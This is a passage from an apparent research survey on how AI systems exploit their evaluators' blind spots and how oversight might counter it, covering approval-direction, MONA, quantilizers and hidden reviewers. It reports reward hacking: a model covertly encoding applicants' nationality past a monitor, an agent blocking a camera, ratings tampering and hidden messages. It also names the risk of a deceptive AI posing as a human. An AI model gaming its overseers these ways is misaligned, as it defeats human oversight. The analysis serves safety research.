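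An objection comes too late if the proposal has already taken over the computer the evaluator is reading it on. Christiano suggested having slightly weaker AI systems look for holes in the approval process beforehand and help close them, which assumes that they can find the holes a stronger system would use. He had earlier recommended that a slightly less capable filter screen each proposal before the evaluator reads it. He trusted the filter because it was less capable, but dropped the idea when he realized that stronger systems might implicitly communicate with it anyway. He still supported preparing in advance, though he thought it unclear how well such defences would hold once AI systems were far more intelligent than their users.

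His last answer, which addresses the cause of the problem, is that the agent's internal steps can be approval-directed too. Suppose that while drafting a plan, the agent considers looking "for wording that will stop her asking about drains". This would raise the final rating, but she would disapprove of the step itself, so the agent does not take it. An agent that works this way never searches for her errors, though it can still run into one by accident, as the contractor did.

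This can't apply to every step of a computation. A program can't work out whether the evaluator would approve each time it copies a number in memory, because working that out also requires copying numbers. So at some level there are routines whose steps nobody rates. Christiano expects these to be weaker than the evaluator, which would make their exploitation of her errors "a much smaller and more familiar concern". But a simple routine can still search through many options, as the program that compares bridge plans does. Christiano has conceded in discussion that even a dumb generator will find actions that the evaluator misjudges if it searches far enough.

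Ordinary training poses a further difficulty because developers adjust a system to make its final output score higher and don't rate its internal steps. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano distinguishes two ways to organize an agent's internal decisions. Each decision can serve the rating of the final action, or it can follow its own standard of what the evaluator would approve at that point. He prefers the second where feasible. He notes that ordinary training can be described as a crude version of it, but if the version is too crude, the internal decisions end up serving the final rating, which brings back the pressure to find the evaluator's errors. In the discussion with commenters, he called internal approval "not really relevant" for general AI built with current methods.

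In *In defense of maximization*, Paul Christiano said he had no credible concrete scenario in which maximizing approval was especially problematic. He regarded the use of approval to organize an AI system's internal behaviour as the biggest open question. He also said he would feel more comfortable with systems that don't use their ingenuity to exploit their users.

### Informed oversight

If internal steps go unrated, the evaluator has to judge the proposal itself. Christiano argues that she needs to know everything the AI system knows about the action, but doesn't need to know more. Suppose the agent must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The evaluator doesn't need to find out where the diamond is. She only needs to work out which box is more likely to contain it, given the agent's evidence and at least as much time to think as the agent has. The agent then does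 as well by predicting her answer as by predicting which box holds the diamond. By contrast, an evaluator who had to judge whole futures would need to settle what kind of society she wants billions of years from now.

When this standard is met, the system can't know about a flaw the evaluator has missed. The standard doesn't help when neither knows about the flaw, as when a program that only compares ratings picks the plan with the bad drains.

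Even this standard is hard to meet. Christiano calls the problem informed oversight, and Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains why an evaluator smarter than the agent can still fail at it. While choosing an action, the agent may have thoughts that the evaluator never has. Suppose an agent is asked for part of a Sudoku grid that is consistent with some full solution. It solves the puzzle and submits a few of the squares. The evaluator can find solutions of her own, but most of them don't match these squares, so she can't tell whether they belong to a full solution.

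In another example, the agent should produce cat pictures that contain no hidden messages. The evaluator can't detect the messages, so she has to score all cat pictures alike. She either rewards pictures with messages or fails to reward clean ones.

Showing the evaluator the agent's thought process would help only if she understood how the agent's mind works. A commenter on the Arbital page pointed out that the two examples differ. The agent can justify its Sudoku fragment by revealing the whole solution, and rewarding it for doing so is easy. There is a short proof that a picture contains a hidden message, once someone points to the message, but no short proof that it doesn't. Most real decisions have many arguments on both sides, so the commenter asked how the evaluator can get the agent to give her the arguments against its own proposal.

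Here the search itself makes actions harder to evaluate. When an evaluator makes a sophisticated decision herself, she normally understands why it works. An agent that searches through many considerations to find an action will come across considerations she never thought of, and her rating won't account for them. Christiano notes that she would face the same danger if she ran a very powerful search herself.

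Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, discusses a remedy Christiano had raised, which is to reward the agent for the evaluator's rating plus a measure of how informative its explanation is. Saunders objects that this goes wrong when a good explanation lowers the rating. Suppose the engineer rates the bridge plan at 82 if she doesn't hear about the drains and at 35 if she does, and that a vague explanation earns 5 points and a full one earns 20. The vague explanation then totals 87 and the full one 55. If developers make explanations count four times as much, the full one totals 115 and the vague one 102. But the agent also chooses the plan, and it now has a reason to choose plans with a lot to explain. The comment on Arbital describes the same side effect, in which the agent picks actions because they are rich in information.

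### Do supervisors improve along with planners?

Christiano's hope depends on AI assistants keeping pace with the agent they help to judge. Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture questioned this in a written discussion with him in December 2022. They considered a planner, which proposes actions, and a supervisor, which helps people evaluate a random sample of them. Christiano argued that training will favour a planner that tries to produce good actions if any action it knows people would dislike on reflection predictably gets a low reward. He thought this could fail mainly because the evaluations were not good enough, or because the planner behaved well in training only to serve its own long-term aims. The supervisor addresses the first problem.

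Alfour's scenario resembles the case of the ruined bearings, where the damage can take years to show. At first, the supervisor and the people it helps can judge a plan's effects up to a day ahead, and the planner learns to avoid plans that go wrong within a day. Then the planner becomes able to plan years ahead. It proposes a plan that will go wrong much later, and they approve it.

Christiano thought that however the planner had learned to plan years ahead without carrying out such plans, the supervisor could learn in the same way. In the simplest version he described, the two are parts of a single model and learn from the same data. With the supervisor's help, people reward the planner for the consequences they expect from its plans and the supervisor for the accuracy of its answers. Alfour suggested that a planner might try ten techniques on the internet and keep the one that worked. Christiano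 replied that the supervisor would see the results of those trials too. If the planner proposes using a tool, the supervisor judges whether this is wise before the result comes in, and both then learn from the result.

Christiano made the stronger argument on this point, since Alfour didn't produce a mechanism that would improve the planner without also improving the supervisor. But Christiano showed only that the supervisor could know what the planner knows, not that it would tell people. He said his own work focused on cases where the planner implicitly understands the consequences of a plan and the supervisor doesn't use that understanding in its answers. He argued that training can always make the supervisor report the planner's beliefs, and will do something else only if that scores better. But the people who score the answers have blind spots too. If a true warning about bearings sounds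 far-fetched to them, a false reassurance scores better. Their errors then affect the answers instead of the plans. That may still be progress, because the answer to "Where does this drain discharge?" is easier to check than the answer to "Is this a good repair?"

Alfour also worried that the planner might come to work with so many tools, notes and other programs that most of the thinking would happen outside it, and people would see less and less of what mattered. Christiano thought this only said the planner is hard to align because it will become part of something else that is hard to align, and that the argument eventually has to explain what the real difficulty is. He also pointed out that the evaluations of the planner's decisions already cover their effects on later systems. They agreed that a model with a notepad can think in ways that differ in kind from what happens inside the model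 alone, and that such a system could disempower everyone without any internal representation of doing so.

### Approving a step before its results are in

Researchers have built and tested two training methods that implement parts of this programme. Both use reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat behaviour that earned high reward.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes decoupled approval for systems that can interfere with the feedback they receive. The system takes one action and separately draws a second from the same set of options, and the evaluator rates the second. Suppose a system can either do honest work, which deserves a rating of 70, or tamper with the ratings database, which deserves 10 but adds 80 points to the next rating. With ordinary feedback, tampering earns 90 and honest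 work earns 70, so training favours tampering. With decoupled approval, if the system has just tampered, honest work is rated 150 and tampering 90. If it has just worked honestly, the ratings are 70 and 10. Honest work is rated 60 points higher in both cases, so training favours it.

The method works because the tampering inflates every answer equally. It would fail if the system could raise only the ratings for tampering. The method also assumes that an evaluator gives the right answer when her database is untouched, so it can't help with the drains, which she would rate highly in good faith.

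*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses systems that use one step to corrupt the judgement of a later one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose the action that maximizes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward for the current step and the factor γ, which is at most 1, discounts later rewards. An early step can therefore be rewarded for making a later one look good. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", keeps only the current step's reward and adds the evaluator's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The system can still learn long-term strategies, but the foresight comes from the evaluator, who must not see the outcome. Filan (2025), introducing an interview with David Lindner, one of the method's developers, describes it as optimizing actions against a person's sense of whether they are generally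 good.

The group, from Google DeepMind, tried MONA in three environments where they expected ordinary training to go wrong:

| Environment | What the system does | How it can cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Writes tests for a coding problem, then code that must pass them | Write tests that are correct but trivially easy to pass |
| Loan decisions | Rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten text | Hide the nationality in the rewritten text |
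| Grid world | Pushes one of two blocks into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera, then push in both blocks for a double reward |

The first two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and had only two steps. Both training methods used the same reward function. In the programming task, a language model rated whether each test was valid and correct but ignored how much of the problem the tests covered. Ordinary training led to easy tests and high rewards, but the code did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote better code.

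In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues arranged the data so that nationality always indicated the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Systems trained with either method almost never triggered it, but the ordinary system scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary system's performance fell sharply, but the MONA system's did not change. The MONA system scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

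The experiment shows that rewarding the final decision led the system to pass nationality through covertly, and that removing that reward from the first step stopped it. It does not show that the monitor taught the system to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the system still encoded it covertly. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

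In the grid world, optimizing more steps ahead tended to improve the system's performance, but it also made the system more likely to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the evaluator's foresight, the system had to optimize further ahead to do the job well. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a number of steps at which it performed strongly without cheating.

These results support Christiano's reasons for approving actions instead of outcomes. Suppose a planning system drafts the checklist that an engineer will later use to judge its bridge plan. Ordinary training rewards a checklist that omits drainage if the plan passes, while MONA rewards the checklist only according to the engineer's opinion of it. She may still miss the omission, but training doesn't push the system towards it.

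MONA does not fix flaws within a single step, however, and a search for one highly rated plan is a single step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that in the programming task, a system could still write code that checks for the expected test cases and returns memorized answers. They also find that a MONA system still has an incentive to influence its current approval, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. They hope to turn the hard problem of multi-step cheating into the easier one of judging single steps. This requires steps small enough for people to judge accurately, and they don't know how small that is for a strongly superhuman system.

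As Christiano foresaw, MONA almost by definition earns less reward than ordinary training, and it won't learn strategies that are excellent for reasons nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which top players at first took for a blunder. A system that needed their approval would probably not have learned it. The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, since people could still catch and patch most cheating.

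### Stronger evaluators and real outcomes

One way to improve the evaluator's foresight is to let her see what a step leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this, which they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval. In the loan task, a frozen copy of a model completed the job after each rewritten application, and the quality of its decision served as the approval. The system being trained still quickly learned to cheat, even though it could no longer coordinate with its future self. It conveyed the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model detected and used this signal without anyone having intended it.

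A more capable evaluator can bring the same problem back. Farquhar and colleagues imagine one who uses a prediction market to estimate how well each step will work out. In the loan task, traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The evaluator would then approve the step because of the cheating, without knowing about it. The market would have helped her predict the measured reward, when she wanted to know whether the step was a good one.

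Keeping outcomes from the evaluator also has a drawback. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed showing evaluators the simulated consequences of an AI system's advice before they rate it, to discourage answers that merely please. This might well save the bridge, because an engineer who saw the state of the bearings after five years would never approve the drains. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to withhold this hindsight from very capable systems and to deal with single-step flaws by strengthening oversight in other ways. A simulation would help the engineer only if it modelled salt and steel correctly, and a strong search would favour plans that exploit its errors and do badly on the real bridge.

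## The case for limiting how hard the system searches

MONA doesn't limit how hard the system searches for one highly rated plan, and some researchers would rather weaken that search. When the system compared only 100 plans, the engineer's blind spot rarely led to the loss of a bridge. Weakening the search doesn't require anyone to discover that drains matter, which is a large advantage if nobody can list the blind spots in advance.

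### Mild optimization and conservative planning

Mild optimization is Yudkowsky's term for doing a task well enough without pushing for ever higher scores. If asked to paint one car pink, a mild optimizer paints the car and stops. A maximizer might also repaint the car, guard it and lock up people who own spray paint, because each step slightly raises the probability that the car is pink.

This is hard to turn into a rule. The obvious attempt is to accept any plan that meets a pass mark, which economists call satisficing. Suppose the engineer will accept any plan rated 75 or more. Three of her five plans pass, including the one with the bad drains, rated 82, and the rule lets the system return it. A system could also meet the mark by building a second system that maximizes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) notes that maximizing can be an extremely effective way to satisfice.

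Conservative planning limits the search less directly. The system stays inside a boundary drawn tightly around examples that people have already accepted, or uses strategies similar to accepted ones. A conservative planner could rearrange the night-time stages of a deck replacement, but it would avoid any drain layout that no earlier repair had used, even without information about salt and bearings. Yudkowsky expects this to help because the system searches a much smaller space with fewer errors in it. He also warns that Goodhart's Curse could apply to the boundary. If "similar" means similar in cost, materials and closure time, a plan with new drains may count as familiar.

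### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, formalized mild optimization in *Quantilizers* (2016). Her proposal starts from a reference distribution, which is the range of plans a system would produce without searching for high scores, for example by imitating contractors. A quantilizer ranks these plans by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. When q is 100 per cent, it imitates the contractors, and as q shrinks towards zero, it approaches always picking the best-scoring plan they could have produced.

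A simple way to build one takes four steps:

1. Draw n plans from the reference distribution, say 10,000.
2. Rank them by approval score.
3. Keep the top qn plans, which is 100 of them if q is 1 per cent.
4. Pick one of those at random.

Best-of-N would take the single top plan out of the 10,000. The quantilizer is as likely to take the 100th.

To state Taylor's guarantee, write γ(a) for the probability of plan a under the reference distribution and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Plans in the top fraction have Q(a) = γ(a)/q, and the rest have Q(a) = 0. (If one plan straddles the cutoff, it gets whatever probability is left over.) So for every plan,

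Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm in plan a that the score leaves out. This harm can be zero but not negative. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of Q(a)c(a) over all plans, and therefore

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The last sum is the expected harm of the reference distribution. A quantilizer with q at 10 per cent has at most 10 times the expected harm of imitation, and one with q at 1 per cent has at most 100 times. The four-step version obeys the same limit because a plan appears nγ(a) times on average among the n draws, and the system picks each copy with a probability of at most 1/(qn).

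If one contractor's plan in 10,000 has the bad drains, a 1 per cent quantilizer picks a flawed plan for any one bridge at most 1 per cent of the time. If the city uses the system for 100 bridges and the choices are independent, the chance of at least one flawed plan can reach 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the city used the contractors' own plans instead, that chance would be about 1 per cent.

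The proof makes no assumption about how the engineer errs, so the limit would be the same whether the drains raised her rating by five points or by 500. To set the limit, she needs to know only how common her blind spots are, whereas the correction by Bayes' rule requires her to know more.

### Why pick at random?

Taylor proved that a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring plans, gets the highest average score of any rule with the same limit on expected harm. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the proof. If a rule picks some plan t times as often as the reference distribution does, and all the hidden harm is in that plan, the rule does t times the expected harm of imitation. To keep the worst case down to 1/q times the harm of imitation, a rule must never favour any plan by more than a factor of 1/q. A quantilizer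 gets the highest average score within that limit by using the full factor on the best-scoring plans and never picking the rest. It can give up some value if the engineer's errors are plain noise, since the top plan then has the highest expected value.

Best-of-N has a similar limit. The system can only pick a plan that is among the N candidates, so its chance of picking any given plan is at most N times that plan's reference probability. Best-of-100 is the same as Taylor's four-step procedure with n at 100 and q at 1 per cent. Much of the protection therefore comes from keeping N small, and Taylor's procedure lets the system consider more plans without losing that protection.

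How small q should be depends on how bad the unseen harm is. In the hidden-flaw case, with a ruined bridge again counted as −100, the trade-off looks like this:

| q | Average V of an unflawed choice | Highest chance of a flawed choice | Chance of at least one in 100 uses | Expected V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 0 | 0.01% | 1% | about 0 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.1% | 10% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 1.9 | 1% | 63% | 0.9 |
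| 0.1% | 2.4 | 10% | over 99% | about −8 |

The expected value peaks at about 1.3, when q is near 4 per cent, compared with a peak of 1.1 for best-of-N. But if a ruined bridge counts as −10,000, the system should do little more than imitate. Carey likewise argues in *When to use quantilization* (2019) that a quantilizer beats imitation only if some plans are both fairly common and much better than average.

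The engineer might do better still by rejecting the highest-rated plans. If she excludes those rated above 3.6, the point beyond which she should expect a loss, and picks at random from the rest of the top 1 per cent, the chance of a flawed plan falls from 1 per cent to about 0.08 per cent, with almost no drop in quality. Taylor's guarantee covers the case where she doesn't know where to put the cutoff, so the harmful plans could just as well be rated below it.

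### Hidden benefits

The proof also assumed that the score leaves out only harms. Suppose half of the contractors' plans include drip trays that protect the bearings, and the engineer notices the added cost but not the trays. A plan with trays is worth 10 points more than she thinks, and a plan without them 10 points less, so on average the contractors' plans are worth what she thinks. A quantilizer that picks from the top half of her ranking takes only plans without trays, so the city loses 10 points every time, whereas imitating the contractors would lose nothing on average.

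Carey extends Taylor's theorem to cover this. If a plan's hidden value never exceeds c, and contractors' plans lose at most k in hidden value on average, a quantilizer loses at most k/q + (1 − q)c/q. In the example, k is 0, c is 10 and q is a half, so the limit is 10. If hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large, the limit disappears and only imitation has a guarantee. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits don't, either imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee than anything in between.

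Carey thinks Taylor's assumption could fit some tasks, but not fully general, autonomous ones, whose actions have complex effects far into the future. For a task to be suitable, doing somewhat better than a person must be enough, and people must convey everything important through either the score or their example. The system must also not crowd out rare, very large benefits that nobody has noticed. He leaves open whether any important task meets these conditions.

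He also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score was a poor proxy. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley but earned its score for moving right. In another, a one-legged hopping robot earned its score for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which players can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. For each task, he trained quantilizers to copy the highest-scoring share of recorded human attempts, and compared them with systems that copied all the attempts and systems that maximized the score. The maximizers gamed the score and did badly by the true standard on all three tasks. The quantilizers beat them on all three, although the theory didn't guarantee that they would.

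The quantilizers compared less favourably with plain imitation. On the hopping task, a quantilizer that copied the top 1 per cent of attempts did substantially better than one that copied them all, but on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those was pinball, which the theory had favoured and which was the one task where hidden value could only be negative. Carey points out that the quantilizers learned from a limited sample of attempts and only approximated the ideal distribution. With just 380 recorded pinball games, a small top share leaves very little to copy. The tests show that limiting the search avoided the gaming, but they are weaker evidence that it kept any benefit of searching.

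### Penalties for straying from the reference distribution

Developers usually train a language model against a learned scorer rather than drawing thousands of outputs and picking one. To limit the search, they subtract a penalty from the score for straying from the original model, which serves as the reference distribution.

Write π(a) for the probability that the adjusted model produces output a and γ(a) for its probability under the original model. The ratio π(a)/γ(a) is how many times more often the adjusted model produces a. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of this ratio over the adjusted model's outputs:

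KL(π‖γ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/γ(a)).

The chi-squared divergence is the average of the ratio itself, minus one:

χ²(π‖γ) = Σ π(a)(π(a)/γ(a)) − 1.

Both are zero if the model hasn't changed. A quantilizer instead caps the ratio of any output's new probability to its original probability at 1/q. Because the logarithm grows slowly, KL divergence increases only a little when an extremely rare output becomes much more common, as long as the model still doesn't produce it often.

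Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that a KL penalty can fail when the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance of an error above x is e^(−√x) in the original model, and the adjusted model behaves the same except that one output in a million comes from the region where the error is at least 100 million. Those outputs add about 100 to the average score. The log of the ratio between their new and old probabilities is about 10,000, but they are so rare that the KL divergence is only about 0.01. If instead one output in a billion has an error of at least a trillion, the average score rises by about 1,000 and the KL divergence drops to about 0.001. The score can grow without limit while the penalty shrinks towards zero, and the outputs are on average no better than the original model's.

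This result shows that such a model exists, not that training will find it. Random sampling would in practice never produce an output with a probability of e^(−10,000), although a system that can find a flaw in the scorer by reasoning wouldn't need to sample. Kwa and colleagues also found that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, true value rises without limit as the KL penalty is loosened. The errors looked light-tailed in the real reward models they measured, but they cautioned that future sources of reward might be different.

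The chi-squared penalty rules out the heavy-tailed trick because it grows with the ratio itself, and a ratio of e^10,000 makes it enormous even on one output in a million. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, if the scorer's errors have standard deviation σ under the original model, the average error can't rise by more than σ√χ². Picking at random from the top half of plans, for example, has a chi-squared divergence of 1. In the noisy-ratings case, where σ is 1, this raises the engineer's average rating by 1.13. At most 1 of that can be error, so the bridges must be at least 0.13 better, and they are actually 0.56 better. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan make the general case for this penalty in *Correlated Proxies* (2025), and prefer to compare the situations a system ends up in instead of its individual choices.

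The guarantee weakens quickly as the system searches harder. A 1 per cent quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of 99, so the average error could rise by almost 10, while the average rating rises by only 3.8. The penalty also depends on σ, which rare disasters can dominate. An engineer who has looked at 100 contractors' plans, none of them flawed, will underestimate σ.

Some ways of combining a score with imitation give even less protection. Carey points out that if a system adds a bonus for typical actions to each action's score and then takes the action with the highest total, it still settles on one action, which can contain unlimited hidden harm. A KL penalty is better because it applies to the whole distribution of outputs and spreads the system's choices out, though it can still fail when there are heavy-tailed errors in the score.

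### Unsafe reference plans

All of these limits depend on the reference distribution. In the earlier example, one contractor's plan in a hundred had the bad drains, so the limit on a 1 per cent quantilizer's chance of choosing such a plan is 100 per cent, which is no protection. The engineer can't remove the flawed plans first because she can't see the flaw.

Adam Jermyn, in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), considers where a trustworthy reference distribution might come from. Nobody can write one down, but developers could train a language model on human text and ask it to continue a description of how a good person would accomplish the task. Usually the model would describe what a good person might do, but sometimes it would write as someone who only thinks he is good. If developers ask for an extremely capable person, or keep only a tiny top fraction of the outputs, they make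 unusual authors more likely, including, in the worst case, a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant human biologist.

A commenter replied that nobody proposed quantilizers to make such models safer. Quantilizers are meant to be safer than a system that doesn't start from human behaviour at all, in cases where the training data is safe and a light filter is enough. The commenter agreed that unsafe training data was a more serious worry than any harm from the filtering. This division of the problem seems right to me, and it leaves the harder part, ensuring the data is safe, to whoever collects it.

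People may also change their behaviour once they know about the filter. A commenter on Carey's post compared quantilizing to giving teachers a bonus for passing a fixed mark, which good teachers could reach without teaching to the test. Carey answered that if every teacher exploits the test as far as possible, there may be no limit on the counterfeit performance. Contractors who learn that the city picks from the top 1 per cent of their plans have a similar reason to make cheap plans look good, and the record of their past work then becomes a weaker guide to the new plans.

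### Plans that a weak search gives up

The inequality that limits harmful plans also limits exceptionally good ones. If contractors would come up with an excellent new repair method once in a million plans, a 1 per cent quantilizer proposes it at most once in 10,000 uses. Jermyn gives the example of a system that copies a good person, which is very unlikely to take over the world but also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. He concludes that quantilizing adds little, because the quantilizer becomes more dangerous to the same extent that it becomes more powerful.

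That conclusion is too strong if good plans are much more common than ruinous ones. Suppose one in 100 of the contractors' plans is excellent, one in 10,000 is ruinous, and the engineer ranks both kinds above the rest. A 1 per cent quantilizer then picks an excellent plan about 99 per cent of the time. If excellent plans are as rare as ruinous ones, a search strong enough to find excellent plans will find ruinous ones about as often. Bridge repair is probably more like the first case, and the ambitious plans that worry Yudkowsky and Soares are probably more like the second.

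Jermyn also objects to the computing power required. Selecting the top 1 per cent takes about 100 draws, but narrows the choice less than seven yes-or-no questions would. Each further halving of q doubles the number of draws. He suspects that developers would do better to use the computing power on a bigger model. Commenters suggested training a new model on the filtered outputs, so that the extra sampling is needed only once. The *Quantilization* entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

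Another commenter proposed feeding a model's best outputs back into its training, so that its ordinary output gradually improves. Each round weakens the guarantee. If each round keeps the top 10 per cent of the round before, the limit on harm is 1,000 times the original level after three rounds, compared with 10 times after one. Jermyn found a gradual path somewhat better than asking for superhuman work directly, but he thought it could still lead continuously from an average person to a very dangerous system.

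Taylor's own suggestion was "targeted impact", which limits the system's effects in some chosen domain without requiring it to have little impact overall. MIRI presents this as a possible way to get more of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional increase in harm, but Jermyn could not see where the improvement came from.

### Loopholes in mildness

Yudkowsky expects that if a definition of mild optimization is imperfect, Goodhart's Curse may select for whatever loophole allows a lot of optimization. He still thought a version that works most of the time could avoid much of the damage. With a pass mark, the loophole was to build a maximizer. A quantilizer can avoid that loophole because it can't do anything much more often than contractors do, and they almost never hand the job to a maximizer.

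When the system makes repeated choices, ordinary steps can add up to a bizarre plan. Suppose it drafts a bridge plan in ten decisions, each time picking from the top half of what a contractor might do next. No single choice is more than twice as likely as usual, but the whole plan can be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. Ten mild decisions can thus allow about as much harm as one search with q at 0.1 per cent. MIRI's summary of the paper says that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and also where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences.

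Quantilizing over whole plans instead of steps closes this loophole for a single bridge. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) extends the method to systems that act many times in a changing environment, with a penalty for departing from the reference behaviour. She showed that finding the best policy doesn't take qualitatively more computation than ordinary optimization. Her version assumes that the harms at different steps are independent, which would fail if one decision sets up the harm in a later one.

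Limiting the search shrinks the optimizer's curse but doesn't remove it, because, as some critics point out, any preference for highly rated plans favours overrated ones. With a 1 per cent quantilizer in the noisy-ratings case, the engineer still overrates the chosen plan by about 1.9, but the city also gets a bridge that is 1.9 better than average. The bias matters if it can grow indefinitely as systems get stronger, but Taylor's limit stays the same however well the system scores plans, as long as q and the reference distribution don't change. How many times people use the system, and whether they can recover from its worst mistake, then become important.

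### Setting the limit

A developer might hope to stop searching when further optimization starts to do harm. Stuart Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* shows that just knowing this point exists is useful. A system that treats its proxy as equally likely to err in either direction will maximize the proxy. If it also accounts for the fact that the proxy's maximum is worse than some default policy, the errors are no longer symmetric, and maximizing the proxy is generally not the best policy.

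One commenter expected the system to find a different extreme plan that the warning didn't cover. Another showed that the warning gives little guidance on when to stop, because the proxy looks the same whether the system should stop immediately, later or never. Suppose true value is x + 2y, the proxy is x, and x and y share a pool of 20 units. If x starts at 2 and y at 10, raising x increases true value from 22 to 30, then lowers it to 20 as x takes units from y. Raising x would have reduced true value from the start if the pool had already been full, and would always have increased it if the pool had no limit.

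Maier and colleagues see this uncertainty as a reason to limit the search on principle. They argue that for general-purpose AI the harm could include an irreversible loss of control, so developers can't find the turning point by crossing it.

Quantilizers suggest a way to set the limit on search. The city needs to know how often ordinary plans ruin bridges, not where the search turns harmful. It can estimate that rate from repairs contractors have already made, including those old enough for ruined bearings to show, but it needs a large number of them. If the city has inspected 3,000 old repairs and found no ruined bearings, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. A 1 per cent quantilizer could then still choose a ruinous plan up to 10 per cent of the time. To bring that down to 1 per cent, the city would need about 30,000 clean repairs, or it would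 have to make the system search less.

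## The case for varying or hiding the evaluators

Limiting the search makes the system less likely to find plans that exploit the engineer's blind spots, but the blind spots remain. Another response is to vary the reviewer and hide who it will be. The plan with the bad drains won because every plan went to the same engineer. If the city has three engineers and the system can't tell which of them will review a plan, a plan that exploits one engineer's blind spots may go to another.

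In the simplest version, the city picks a reviewer at random after the system submits its plan. A system that learned the reviewer's name first could search for plans that this reviewer would overrate.

The city could also send each plan to all three engineers and build only what all of them approve. Or it could keep a single reviewer and hide what she will check, perhaps by having her choose her criteria after the plan arrives. Finally, the city could replace its reviewers periodically, so that what a system has learned about one of them goes out of date.

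### What a random draw buys

Suppose the system can predict how each of k engineers would rate any plan, and it proposes the plan with the highest expected rating. Engineer i's rating of plan p consists of the plan's true value, an error s that all the engineers share, and an error u that is hers alone:

Aᵢ(p) = V(p) + s(p) + uᵢ(p).

If each engineer is equally likely to be the reviewer, the expected rating is

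(1/k) Σ Aᵢ(p) = V(p) + s(p) + (1/k) Σ uᵢ(p).

If the system doesn't know which of k engineers will be picked at random to rate its plan, the plan's expected rating is the average of all k engineers' ratings. The system therefore ranks plans as it would if the full panel rated them, although only one engineer has to read each plan. An error peculiar to one engineer counts only 1/k as much as it would if that engineer rated every plan, but an error they all share still counts in full.

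Suppose the first engineer doesn't check drains and rates the plan with the bad drains at 82, while her two colleagues do check them and rate it at 38 and 33. That plan averages 51, so it loses to replacing the whole deck, which the three engineers rate at 75, 77 and 79, for an average of 77. But if none of the three checks drains, the flawed plan still averages about 82 and wins despite the lottery.

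Resubmission weakens the protection. A plan that fools one engineer in three has a one-in-three chance of passing a single review. If the system can resubmit the plan and the city picks an engineer at random each time, the chance of passing within three tries is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 per cent.

Hiding the reviewer does more than this when the search cannot query her. If she comes from another city and no scorer has trained on her ratings, the system can only predict what a typical engineer would say. Her personal errors then no longer affect the ranking, as if k were very large, but errors the system can expect of any engineer still do.

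Uncertainty about the evaluator also discourages flawed plans more when a single rejection carries a large penalty. Suppose two engineers would rate a flawed plan at 100 and a third would rate it at 35, while all three would rate a sound plan at 76. The flawed plan averages 78, so the system chooses it. If the system also loses 60 points for any rating below 50, the flawed plan's average falls to 58 and the system chooses the sound plan.

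### Strategic opacity

Economists have studied the same question about workers who put their effort into whatever their employer measures. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the case for secrecy back to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't know which part the test would cover.

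In their model, a worker has two tasks and knows which one he finds easier. The employer doesn't know, and she wants both done. If she pays the same rate for both, he works only on the easier task. When pay rises in proportion to measured performance, no menu of openly stated pay schemes gets both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks.

The employer can instead commit to tossing a coin, after the work is done, to decide which task earns more. In the simplest case only one of the two tasks pays at all. A worker who dislikes risk will then protect himself by doing some of each, and the gap between his efforts on the two tasks is

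ln λ / (rβ),

where λ is how many times more costly he finds the harder task, β is the pay rate and r is his aversion to risk. With λ at 1.5 and β at 1, a worker with r at 10 puts 0.18 units of effort into the easier task and 0.14 into the harder one. With r at 2 the split is 0.28 to 0.08. With r at 1 or below, he ignores the harder task, just as he would if both tasks paid the same known rate.

A coin toss has no effect on a worker who cares only about his average pay. This weakens the case for hidden evaluators, because ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize its average reward. Developers would have to add risk aversion themselves, for example with a penalty for low ratings.

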